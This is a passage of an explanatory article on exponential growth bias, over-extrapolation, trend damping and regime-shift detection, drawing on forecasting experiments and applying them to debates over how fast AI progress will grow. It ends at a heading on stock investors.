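# Over-extrapolation and exponential growth bias: two opposite errors in judging fast growth

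## Two opposite errors in judging growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate the level that a quantity reaches when it grows at a given compound rate. For example, a saver might guess that $100 growing at 10% a year will come to $300 after 20 years, when it will come to $673. Over-extrapolation is the tendency to expect a recent change or growth rate to persist more than it does. For example, an investor who sees a company's sales double might expect several more doublings that don't happen. The first error makes forecasts of growth too low, while the second makes them too high. People who argue about the speed of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) regularly accuse each other of one of these errors.

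### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. A quantity that starts at y₀ and grows exponentially at rate r per period reaches y₀(1 + r)^t after t periods. Its doubling time is a constant ln 2 / ln(1 + r) periods, which is about 1.7 years at 50% a year. Exponential growth can also be slow, although in everyday speech people use "exponential" for anything fast. At 1% a year, the doubling time is about 70 years.

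Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shortening, whatever the cause. Self-acceleration is the special case in which the quantity speeds up its own growth. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that starts almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The absolute gain per period rises until the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then falls.

The four quantities below all start at 100 and gain 50 in the first year. In the logistic column, the growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling, so it shrinks as the quantity rises.

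| Year | Linear (+50 a year) | Logistic (ceiling of 400) | Exponential (50% a year) | Superexponential (50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 213 | 225 | 240 |
| 3 | 250 | 279 | 338 | 408 |
| 4 | 300 | 335 | 506 | 734 |
| 5 | 350 | 371 | 759 | 1,395 |

After one year, nobody could tell the columns apart. After two, they range from 200 to 240, a spread that fairly modest measurement error would hide. By year five, the largest is four times the smallest. The linear and logistic columns end up close together, though the linear one will keep rising at the same pace and the logistic one has nearly stopped. The doubling time in the last column falls from 1.7 years to 1.1, and a reader could not tell from the numbers alone whether the quantity was speeding up its own growth or an outside cause was.

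A logarithmic scale makes these shapes easier to tell apart. Equal ratios take up equal height, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, superexponential growth bends upwards, and both logistic and linear growth bend downwards.

### Exponential growth bias

*Misperception of exponential growth*, a 1975 paper by the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria, reports what seems to be the first published experiment on the bias. Subjects saw five yearly values of an index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and intuitively estimated its value five years later. The correct answer for that series is 22,026. Ninety per cent of the subjects gave less than half the correct value.

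Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe those answers with a simple model. If a series multiplies by e^b each year, people extend it as if it multiplied by about e^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent that they take into account. A second parameter represents a person's general willingness to name large numbers. For most subjects, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With a β of 0.20, people treat a yearly factor of 2.72 as 1.22, and their forecast for the series above comes out near 400, less than 2% of the right answer. Extending a straight line through the last two points for five more years would have come closer, at 613.

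Showing people more data points made their forecasts of exponential growth worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students the same curves as three, five or seven points, and forecasts from seven points were about a third as high as forecasts from three. Their explanation is that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink as the points move closer together. Forecasts improved when Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the series so that it fell, for example by showing the litres of petrol a dollar buys instead of the price level. About a quarter of their subjects then extrapolated correctly.

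Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, reviewed the 1975 experiment and called it "seriously flawed", while noting that researchers cite it more and more. More generally, most real processes that start out exponential eventually level off, so a low answer on this type of task might come from a sensible expectation rather than bad compounding. The experimenters told subjects to assume that nothing would stop the trend, but could not ensure that they believed it. Questions about interest rates are less open to this objection, since a savings account at a stated rate has no ceiling.

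In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, the economists Stango and Zinman (2009) studied the bias using American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. Respondents estimated the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and the interest rate that implied. A total of $1,200 implies an annual rate of about 35%, because the borrower pays the debt down month by month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. The tempting answer is 20%. About 98% of respondents gave too low a rate. The more biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics.

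That is a rough yardstick, as Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), point out: it is a single unpaid question, it takes several steps of arithmetic, and the answer depends partly on what people believe about typical loan rates. They built a measure with one parameter, α, for the accuracy of a person's perception. At a constant interest rate i, a person with accuracy α thinks that one dollar will grow after T periods to

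(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

With α = 1, the second term vanishes and the formula gives correct compounding, (1 + i)^T. With α = 0, it gives a straight line, 1 + iT. A person with α between 0 and 1 behaves as if only part of the interest earned further interest. Every value of α gives 1 + i after one period, so the bias affects estimates only from the second period on.

Levy and Tasoff put ten questions to 569 members of a US household panel and paid them for accuracy. A typical question asked what fixed sum would equal $100 after 20 periods at 10%. Subjects had a week and could use any help, including a calculator or a friend. A third of them had α = 0, fully linear, and only 4% were correct. The median α was 0.53 in the main results, though the introduction gives 0.6. About three quarters of subjects got a one-period question right, so most of them understood percentages but made mistakes with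 compounding. Neither education nor a chart of the growing balance, shown to some subjects in a second round, made a measurable difference.

The size of the error depends heavily on the growth rate and the time horizon. Someone who thinks fully linearly underestimates the final value by 25% when growth is 5% per period for 20 periods, and by 54% when it is 50% per period for five periods. The percentage error keeps growing over longer horizons.

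How often people underestimate growth, and by how much, also depends on how the growth rate is expressed. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, a 2021 experiment about a spreading disease, 90% of participants who were told that cases grew by 26% a day guessed too low. Their median answer was 15,000, while the correct answer was about 999,000. Among those told that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same speed, 67% guessed too low and the median answer was 256,000. At a slower pace, 65% guessed too low when told that cases grew by 9% a day, and 41% did when told that cases doubled every eight days.

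The way growth is charted also affects how people judge it. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that 521 people extended straight trends accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponential ones. Logarithmic axes seem to reduce this bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, forecasts from logarithmic axes came near the target, while forecasts from linear axes fell well short. Logarithmic axes may even reverse the bias, since participants in *Is my visualization better than yours?* underestimated growth on a linear axis and overestimated it on a logarithmic one.

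### Over-extrapolation

All of this concerns what a growth rate implies if it holds. Over-extrapolation concerns how long it holds. The usual way to make that precise is with persistence, the share of a deviation from the long-run average that remains one period later. If ρ is the true persistence of a growth rate, then

growth next year − average growth = ρ × (growth this year − average growth)

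apart from chance. At ρ = 1 this year's rate carries on unchanged, and at ρ = 0 growth drops back to its average at once. A forecaster acts on some believed persistence, whether or not she could put a number on it, and she over-extrapolates when the believed value is higher than the true one. In a laboratory, experimenters can set ρ themselves and compare. Outside it, nobody knows ρ when the forecast is made, which makes this error much harder to prove than a mistake in compounding. One forecast that turns out too high could just be bad luck.

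Since the errors concern different things, one person can make both at once. Suppose a quantity of 100 has just grown 50% in a year. A forecaster expects the 50% to continue, but she adds where she should compound: 50 a year for five years, so 350. If the rate does hold, the truth is about 759 and she is less than halfway there. Her belief about persistence was right in that world, and the whole miss is exponential growth bias. (Levy and Tasoff's median subject, with α at 0.53, would have said about 441.)

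Now suppose that the growth rate halves each year instead, to 25%, then 12.5% and so on. The true value after five years is about 156, so the same forecast of 350 is more than twice the true value. Her failure to compound hardly matters here, because there is so little growth to compound. A forecaster who foresaw the halving but added up the yearly rates without compounding them would have predicted 148, which is only 5% too low.

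The two errors partly cancel in the second world. If someone teaches the forecaster to compound without changing her belief that growth will stay at 50%, her forecast rises to 759 and her error gets far worse. In a world between the two, growth is 41%, then 34%, 28%, 23% and 19%, each about 82% of the one before. Her forecast of 350 is exactly right in that world, so she would look like an excellent forecaster while making both mistakes.

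### The dispute over AI

Some writers argue that the public underrates AI because it cannot grasp exponential growth. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, attributes the repeated underestimation of AI progress to "exponential blindness". Its main evidence is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The research organisation METR measures it, and the essay puts its doubling time at five to seven months. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues that something that doubles twice a year grows about a millionfold in a decade, so AI's failure to transform the economy so far is little evidence about whether it soon will. This second essay compares the situation with the early weeks of COVID-19, when press reports took comfort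 from there being only 300 infections outside China. It concedes that AI progress could plateau, and that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for the virus.

The opposing view is that enthusiasts extend every steep curve they see. A common example is the annualised revenue of the AI company Anthropic, which rose about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. Three more years at that pace would bring it to $9 trillion, and six would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the world's present output, so the growth must slow. On this view, a trend is worth extending only if the forecaster can say what causes it and why the cause will last, and investors, who have seen the same revenue figures, do not price in another 300-fold rise.

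The laboratory evidence supports the first group less directly than its members tend to assume. It shows that people miscalculate the consequences of a growth rate they have accepted. Someone who expects little from AI may compound correctly but expect growth to slow, and experiments on interest rates can't show whether he is right. The public also usually hears about AI growth in doubling times, and *Intuition and exponential growth* found the bias less common in that form, though still present in two thirds of subjects when growth was fast. The second group's example also has a gap, because an absurd end point in 2032 shows that revenue growth must slow before then, but not whether it will slow next year or after another tenfold rise.

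## Experiments on extending a series

To measure over-extrapolation in the laboratory, experimenters set how persistent a series is, show it to people, and ask them to predict its next values. These experiments have found two seemingly contradictory patterns. People overestimate how long the latest movement will last when a series fluctuates around a fixed average, but underestimate how much of a trend will continue when it is steep.

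### Series that return to an average

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, studied trendless series with more than 1,600 participants. Each series followed the rule

next value = average + ρ × (current value − average) + noise

where ρ is the persistence. The average was 0 and the noise had a standard deviation of 20. Each participant received a series with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. At ρ = 0 every value is fresh noise, and at ρ = 1 the series is a random walk, which has no average to return to.

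The baseline experiment had 207 participants, recruited online. They saw 40 past values, then in each of 40 rounds forecast the next two values before seeing the next one. They earned more for accurate forecasts, and the instructions described the series only as a "stable random process". Afrouzi and colleagues then regressed the forecasts on the latest value. The slope is the persistence the forecasts imply, and a slope above ρ means over-extrapolation. The last three columns below apply the measured slopes to a latest value of 40.

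| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Correct forecast | Participants' forecast | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 8 | 25 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 16 | 31 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The error is largest when shocks vanish immediately, and it disappears for the random walk. Participants adapted only about halfway to the series they saw. From the top of the table to the bottom, the true persistence rises by 1, while the implied persistence rises by 0.54.

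Statistical training didn't help much. The researchers repeated the task with 204 electrical engineering and computer science students at MIT, and told about half of them the form of the rule but not its persistence, ρ. When the true persistence was 0.2, the forecasts of students who knew the form implied a persistence of 0.65, compared with 0.56 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier experiment by Reimers and Harvey (2011), with 2,434 participants, also found that people treat short-lived movements as more persistent than they are.

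### A wrong average or a wrong persistence

In the row with a true persistence of 0.6, the latest value is 40, the correct forecast is 24, and the typical participant says 34. She could arrive at 34 in two ways. She might know that the average is 0 but think that the persistence is 0.85, since 0.85 × 40 = 34. Or she might have the persistence right but think that the average is 25, since 25 + 0.6 × (40 − 25) = 34.

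Her forecast for ten periods ahead can show which mistake she is making, though her forecast for the next period can't. The correct answer by then is about 0.2. If she is wrong only about the persistence, she still expects the deviation to fade, and her forecast is about 8. If she is wrong about the average, her forecast settles at about 25. Afrouzi and colleagues asked for forecasts two, five and ten periods ahead and found that overreaction was stronger at longer horizons, so they favour the explanation that people misjudge the average. Applied to growth, this would mean that a person who sees one unusually fast year revises her estimate of normal growth, which affects her forecasts for all later years as well as the next one.

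Their explanation for the wrong average is that the latest value comes to mind without effort, while working through earlier values takes some. The forecaster starts by treating the latest value as her estimate of the average. She then improves the estimate by considering older values, and stops when more accuracy is no longer worth the effort. If w is the weight that the latest value x keeps in her estimate, and the true average is 0, her forecast for h periods ahead is

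forecast = ρ^h × x + (1 − ρ^h) × w × x

The first term is the correct forecast and the second is the overreaction. The factor (1 − ρ^h) measures how much the long-run average matters to the forecast. It is small when persistence is high, because the current value is then a good guide to later ones, and it grows as people forecast further ahead. In the table, the weight w is 0.45 for a persistence of 0 and between about 0.5 and 0.65 for persistences from 0.2 to 0.8. People therefore seem to move their estimate of the average roughly halfway to the latest value whatever the series, and the overreaction shrinks down the table mainly because the average matters less.

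Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues described the effort in an earlier version, *Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), as retrieving past information into working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once. This is a little misleading, since participants could see past values on the screen and didn't need to remember them. The limit would have to be on how many values a person can attend to at once, which psychologists put at a few items.

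Most older models of expectations fit these data worse. Some assume that people apply a fixed rule to recent values, which makes the implied persistence nearly the same for every series, so they predict too much overreaction to short-lived shocks. A newer model, diagnostic expectations, predicts too little overreaction to such shocks. It assumes that people start from the correct forecast and exaggerate the effect of the latest surprise on it. When ρ = 0, a surprise has no effect on the correct forecast, so the model predicts no error, but the participants' implied persistence was 0.45.

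Two changes to the screen supported the attention account. One added a red line at zero, the true average. The other required participants to click on the value from ten periods earlier before making each forecast. Each change weakened the link between the latest value and the error in the next-period forecast by about two thirds.

Other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation, so the overreaction is better established than its cause. If people overreact mainly because they have the wrong average in mind, telling them the right one should remove most of the overreaction. When Afrouzi and colleagues tried this, the overreaction fell by only a fifth to a third, depending on the calculation, which was barely distinguishable from no change. Higher pay made no measurable difference, although a person who weighs effort against accuracy should look back further when accuracy pays more.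 People may be less affected by a fact they have read than by a plotted line they are looking at, and the researchers note that participants often care about things other than money.

### Trend damping

None of these series had a trend. When a series has one, people tend to forecast less change than the trend implies, which researchers call trend damping. Their forecasts fall below an upward trend line and above a downward one. Lawrence and Makridakis reported this in 1989, and several experiments in the following decade used similar mixtures of rising and falling series.

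The usual explanation was that people start from the last value and adjust too little for the trend. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, compared this with two other explanations. People might pull each forecast towards the average trend of the series they have seen during the experiment, which would flatten rising and falling trends alike. Or they might have learned outside the laboratory that trends usually weaken, and forecast accordingly.

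For their first experiment they collected 793 sets of answers online. Each participant saw 20 charts of a company's sales over 50 sessions and forecast the next eight. The curves had the form

y = 50 + 300 × (x/50)^k

plus some noise, where x is the session and y the height on the screen in pixels. All of them reached 350 at session 50, but they got there differently. With k above 1 the curve was getting steeper, with k = 1 it was a straight line, and with k below 1 it was flattening out. Eight sessions later, the curve with k = 2 is at 454, the straight line at 398 and the curve with k = 0.2 at 359.

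Across their first two experiments, Harvey and Reimers found that people forecast too little growth for steep trends but too much for shallow trends and for curves that were flattening out. They call forecasting too much growth anti-damping. They rejected the shortcut explanation, that people start from the last value in the series and adjust too little, because that would make the forecasts too low in all three cases.

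The other curves in the experiment affected people's forecasts. But damping and, to a lesser degree, anti-damping still appeared in a third experiment, in which each person forecast only one series and had no others to average it with. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have a sense of how fast things typically grow and pull their forecasts towards it.

They reached this conclusion by eliminating the alternatives. They had no independent measure of the growth rate people are used to, so they couldn't use their account to predict how steep a trend must be before people damp it. A critic could say that the account explains damping and anti-damping equally well after the fact.

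### Whether damping is a mistake

Damping was a mistake in the experiment because the curves followed the formula exactly, but it may be good judgment outside the laboratory. Harvey and Reimers point out that growth in animal populations, tumours, energy use and new technologies typically follows a logistic curve, because resources run short. Someone who has seen many such curves has reason to expect a steep one to level off, so some of the low forecasts in the early experiments on exponential growth bias may have come from damping rather than from errors in compounding.

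There is also direct evidence that damping improves forecasts. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie took 1,001 real series from a forecasting competition and compared a statistical method that extends the trend in a straight line with a version that lets the trend fade. The fading version did better at longer horizons, and a later competition with 3,003 series gave the same result. Gardner and McKenzie also concluded that forecasters should damp noisy series more, which people do.

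These are averages over many series, so they don't show that any particular trend is about to weaken. A forecaster who always damps will do well on most series and badly on the few that keep their pace for a long time. The experiments also don't show how much to damp forecasts of a quantity that people have rarely seen, because the argument from experience only holds if the new series resembles the old ones.

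Damping and overreaction have the same general shape. In both types of experiment, people seem to start with an expectation of how a series usually behaves and adjust only part of the way to the one they see. They therefore make too much of a movement that will vanish quickly and too little of a steep trend that will last. A single fast year of growth could be either of these, so whether people will expect too much or too little from it depends on something that neither they nor the experimenters can read off the last data point. (Telling a passing shock from a lasting change in the process is a separate problem, with its own experiments.)

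### Betting on price trends

Stock prices have apparent trends that mostly don't last, so people's forecasts of them can show which of these tendencies is stronger when people look at a market. *Betting on Trends* (De Bondt, 1993) analysed nearly 38,000 forecasts of stock prices and exchange rates and found that non-experts expected past trends to continue, whether upward or downward.

However, they also hedged by giving ranges of possible outcomes that were skewed in the opposite direction from their forecasts. A person who predicted a further rise left more room for a large fall than for a large extra gain. A survey that collected only single-number forecasts would miss this and make people look more committed to the trend than they are.

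Professionals show such inconsistencies too. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* reports an experiment in which students and staff from a large bank's trading room each judged trends in two ways. They were underconfident when they gave probabilities and overconfident when they gave ranges, so whether a trader seems too timid or too bold about a trend depends partly on how the question is asked.

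### Prices or returns

A return is the percentage change in a price, so if a share costs $100, forecasting a price of $108 is the same as forecasting a return of 8%. But Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, found that people who forecast returns extended past trends more strongly than people who forecast prices. Both groups underestimated volatility, and those who forecast returns underestimated it more.

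In *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016) varied the format of the question and the format of the chart separately, in three studies with participants of varying expertise. Participants had higher expectations when asked for returns instead of prices, and lower expectations when shown past returns as bars instead of past prices as a line. Because these effects are opposite, researchers who switch both formats at once could find little or no difference and wrongly conclude that format doesn't matter.

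A fairly natural guess is that the chart has this effect because a price that rises 8% a year appears as a climbing line, which people tend to continue upwards, while the returns appear as a row of equal bars with no slope. It is less obvious why asking for a return should raise expectations.

The studies disagree somewhat about who is less susceptible. In the 2005 study, people with more financial education showed a smaller format effect. The 2016 paper reports that experience was not a useful remedy and that financial professionals were affected too. It also reports a smaller effect among people who scored well on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it.

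### Growth as levels, percentages and log charts

A chart of any growing quantity can show its level, its percentage growth per year, or its level on a logarithmic axis. The experiments suggest that each format would lead readers to make a different error.

A chart of levels on an ordinary axis shows a curve that keeps getting steeper. People damp this kind of trend, so their forecasts are likely to be too low if the growth continues.

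Expressing growth as percentages removes the upward trend and leaves a series that fluctuates around an average, much like those Afrouzi and colleagues used. Suppose growth averages 40% a year, was 60% this year, and has a true persistence of 0.2. The right forecast for next year is 44%. If people reacted to growth rates as participants did to the laboratory series, they would forecast about 52%. If they did so because they had raised their estimate of average growth to about 50%, they would expect the quantity to multiply by 7.8 over five years, when it should multiply by 5.6.

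A comparison within the laboratory data gives a similar result. In a random walk, each change is pure noise, just as each value is when ρ = 0. When participants saw the noise as its own series, a latest value 10 higher raised their forecast by 4.5, though it should have had no effect. When the noise appeared as the latest change in a random walk, a value 10 higher raised their forecast by 11.6, which is 1.6 more than it should have. Afrouzi and colleagues didn't design this as a test of format, but it suggests that people overreact less to the latest growth figure when they see it as part of a chart of levels.

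On a logarithmic chart, the steepness of the line for steady growth depends on how the designer stretches the axes. Harvey and Reimers found damping for steep trends and anti-damping for shallow ones, so the same growth could produce forecasts that are too low on a tall, narrow log chart and too high on a wide, flat one. This may partly explain why the experiments with logarithmic axes have had conflicting results. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying only the shape of the chart.

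## Experiments on noticing that a process has changed

When growth speeds up, an observer has to decide whether the process has changed or the latest figures are unusually high by chance. Researchers call the old and new ways of behaving regimes, and a lasting change from one to the other a regime shift. Companies have made mistakes in both directions. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, recount that Xerox moved resources into an X-ray method of making semiconductors in the late 1980s, after Japanese manufacturers had started to do so. The rest of the industry didn't follow. The bicycle maker Schwinn took the surge in mountain bikes in the late 1970s for a fad and lost its dominance of the American market. These stories don't show what a sensible observer should have believed at the time. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can work out the correct answer and compare people's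 judgments with it.

### How far one fast year should move an observer

Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. In terms of odds, it is

odds of a shift after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the observation is if the shift has happened than if it hasn't.

Suppose a quantity has grown by 40% a year on average, and there is a 5% chance that the average has now risen to 60%. Each year's growth is normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. This year's growth was 58%, which is about twice as likely under the new average as under the old one. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, so the new odds are 2 to 19. The probability of a shift is therefore only 2/21, or about 9.5%, even though this year's growth was close to the new average.

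With four such years in a row, the ratio of 2 applies four times. If no further switch could have happened in the meantime, the odds are 16 to 19 and the probability is about 46%. A fifth year would bring it to 63%. (This assumes that the years are independent apart from the regime. If one temporary subsidy raised growth in all four, they are worth little more than a single observation.)

The noise matters as much as the growth. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 15, growth of 58% would be about 600 times as likely under the new average as under the old one, and a single year at that rate would raise the probability that the average had changed from 5% to 97%.

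### The ball task

Massey and Wu studied this problem with a game involving two urns. In one version, the red urn holds 60% red balls and 40% blue ones, and the blue urn holds the reverse. The computer starts by drawing from the red urn. Before each draw, it has a fixed probability of switching to the blue urn, and once it switches it stays there. Subjects see each ball drawn but not which urn it came from.

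Versions of the game differed in how unstable the process was and how clearly a ball indicated the current regime. The switch probability, which measures instability, was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw. The likelihood ratio of a single blue ball, which measures how clearly it indicates the regime, was 1.5 for the urns above, 3 for urns split 75 to 25 and 9 for urns split 90 to 10.

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each watched 18 sequences of ten balls. The screen displayed both numbers throughout. After every ball, subjects stated the probability that the computer had switched, and earned or lost up to 10 cents depending on how close they were to the truth. This payment rule gave them a reason to answer honestly, at least if they didn't mind small risks. They earned $11.62 on average, while perfect use of Bayes' rule would have earned them $14.23.

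Subjects mostly reacted too little. After a blue ball, they typically raised their probability by 8 percentage points, when they should have raised it by 16 given their own previous answer. They fell short in 11 of the 12 combinations of switch probability and clarity. The shortfall was largest when the process was least stable and the balls were clearest. In that condition, subjects revised their probability by 12 points instead of 23. When the process was most stable and the balls were noisiest, they revised it by 2 points instead of 6. Massey and Wu had predicted this pattern, but it holds only in percentage points. As a share of the correct revision, subjects did slightly worse in the stable, noisy condition (about 40%) than in the unstable, clear one (50%).

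A second experiment, with 32 students, gives better evidence. It also addresses the objection that careless answers alone could produce the pattern, since someone who should say 98% has little room to err upwards. Massey and Wu chose sequences whose correct final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, the probability of a switch should be 41% after three red balls and then three blue ones in a stable, noisy game, and also after red, red, blue, red, blue, red in an unstable, less noisy one. Subjects tended to give higher probabilities when the sequence looked like a change but the game made one unlikely than when the sequence didn't look like a change but the game made one likely.

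In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball for 9 cents per correct answer. The best strategy was to bet on blue once a switch to the blue urn was more likely than not. This time people mostly reacted too much, and changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. They first bet on blue when the true probability of a switch was 11% on average in the most stable and noisy condition, but waited until it was 90% in the most unstable and clear condition.

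Those last two figures probably exaggerate the bias. When the switch probability is 20% and the balls give a clear signal, one blue ball raises the probability of a switch from 20% to about 70%, so even a perfect player's estimate would be well above 50% at the first bet on blue. In the noisy condition, 40% of the balls are blue before any switch, so a player might occasionally guess blue without believing anything has changed.

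### System neglect

Massey and Wu's explanation, which they call system neglect, is that people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produces it. In the game, the signal is the run of balls, and the system is the switch probability and the make-up of the urns. Someone who ignored the system completely would react to three blue balls the same way in every game. She would overreact when switches are rare and blue balls are common even without a switch, and underreact when switches are frequent and a blue ball is strong evidence of one.

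The idea extends work by the psychologists Griffin and Tversky, who in 1992 distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how striking it looks, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. Suppose a coin is biased to come up either 70% heads or 70% tails. Four heads in five flips seem more convincing evidence for heads than 32 in 60. But 32 in 60 is stronger evidence, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and it is four rather than three.

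System neglect is a claim about how people's reactions differ between environments, not about whether they react too much or too little overall. It is therefore compatible with both the first experiment, where people mostly underreacted, and the third, where they mostly overreacted. This also makes it less useful for predicting what people will do in any one case.

A recent replication shows the size of the neglect more clearly. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) gave the ball task to 30 people in a brain scanner. They then fitted the answers with a version of Bayes' rule that allows for each person distorting the switch probability and the likelihood ratio. On average, subjects treated a switch probability of 1% as if it were 3.7%, and one of 10% as if it were 6.5%. They treated a likelihood ratio of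 1.5 as 2.0, and one of 9 as 3.5. George Wu worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent.

The table below applies those averages to the growth example, again assuming no further switches after the first observation. The typical answers in the row with a likelihood ratio of 2 are interpolated, because that ratio lies between two of the values in the experiment.

| Prior probability of a shift | Likelihood ratio | One observation: correct | One observation: typical | Four in a row: correct | Four in a row: typical |
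|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 7% | 5% | 37% |
| 5% | 2 | 9.5% | 10% | 46% | 52% |
| 5% | 3 | 14% | 11% | 81% | 62% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 20% | 99.9% | 91% |

People would do fairly well in the 5% example, but only because it lies near the middle of the range, where overreaction gives way to underreaction. The top row is more worrying for anyone watching a noisy series that rarely changes. After four suggestive observations, the probability of a shift should be 5%, but the typical person would put it above a third. All of the typical answers are based on average fitted values, and individuals varied a lot.

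In the 2005 experiments, practice reduced the neglect a little: it was strongest in the first few sequences, then levelled off without disappearing. Wang and colleagues found that people who distorted the switch probability more were not noticeably more likely to misjudge how informative the balls were. Teaching people how rarely regimes change might therefore not improve their judgment of how much a single observation means.

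### Weak signals and strong signals

People also neglect how clear a signal is when the process cannot change. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people one card from one of two equally likely decks. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had more spades in the same proportion. The participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The share of the more common suit ranged from barely over 50% to about 95%, and the decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the arithmetic awkward.

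Almost everyone moved in the right direction. But participants treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two thirds as strong. If strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a good summary of their answers is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Because the exponent is below 1, perceived strength rises more slowly than true strength. The two are equal when the more common suit makes up 64% of its deck, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. In a follow-up experiment that also varied the prior probability, they were equal at 68%, a ratio of about 2.1. People therefore judge the strength of an observation roughly correctly when it is twice as likely after a shift as before one, much as in the table.

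This helps explain why earlier researchers thought people nearly always react too little in such tasks. In the comparable experiments of previous decades, the more common colour or suit always made up at least 60%, so nobody had tested the range where people react too much.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern differently from Massey and Wu. They suppose that people know which way a piece of news points but can only roughly estimate its strength, so they move their estimate towards a middling value. People with better estimates should therefore be less biased, and the bias was smaller among those who had done more rounds, scored better on a test of cognitive reflection or felt surer of their answers. The explanation applies only when people know which way the news points. When they are unsure, they should react too little, and they may not notice some weak signals.

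People reacted less to several cards than to one card that was as strong as all of them combined, whether the evidence was weak or strong. So someone who overrates one year of fast growth may still underrate a run of five such years.

### From urns to experts

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in a more familiar setting. They asked 500 basketball fans how a made or missed shot changed a team's chance of winning, and compared the answers with estimates from past games. A shot in the first quarter usually has little effect on the result, and fans gave it about 1.6 times the right weight. They gave shots in the fourth quarter less than two thirds of the right weight.

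Prices in real markets behaved similarly. The researchers used over 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and 23 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. They couldn't know the correct probabilities, so they compared how much the probabilities implied by prices moved with how much uncertainty those movements resolved. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little towards the end (roughly the last ten trading days for the options).

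The option prices are the closest thing here to evidence about experts, since professionals do much of the trading in that market. But a price combines many traders' beliefs and also reflects their attitudes to risk, though adjusting for risk attitudes barely changed the result. Excess movement in prices could also come from neglecting prior probabilities rather than overrating weak news. Professional forecasters don't seem to have done the ball task.

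How an expert reacts to new information may depend as much on the question she is asked as on her expertise. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave people the same information and asked some questions about the hidden state and others about future outcomes. People underreacted when they judged the state and overreacted when they forecast the outcomes. Results from the ball task suggest the same split, since people mostly underreacted when they stated the probability of a switch and overreacted when they predicted the next ball. In *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, Bastianello and Imas (2025) find this split across the wider literature, with overreaction more common in forecasting surveys and underreaction more common in experiments on inference. After a jump in growth, an analyst might therefore raise her forecast for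 next year too far but be too slow to say that the underlying trend has changed.

Massey and Wu told their subjects how often the process switched and how clear the signals were, but experts outside the laboratory have to work out both. Experts may also have a stake in the answer. Massey and Wu suggest that a retailer with many shops would be slower to notice a move to online selling than a company that gains from it. Changing course also costs money, so a firm that looks slow may be right to wait for more evidence.

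Experts, including those who interpret measurements of AI progress, are hard to judge mainly because the switch probability is missing. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 1% chance that growth has shifted, another thinks there is a 20% chance, and both then see the four fast years from the example. If they apply Bayes' rule correctly, the first should now say 14% and the second 80%. Each may think the other is misreading the data, although they disagree only about how likely a shift was before they saw it.

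## Stock investors and analysts

Surveys have recorded investors' expectations for decades, so researchers can check whether people who expected a good run in the stock market to continue were disappointed. They have to judge those expectations against later returns because nobody knows the correct forecast for the market, whereas experimenters know it for a series they have designed.

### What investors expect after a good year

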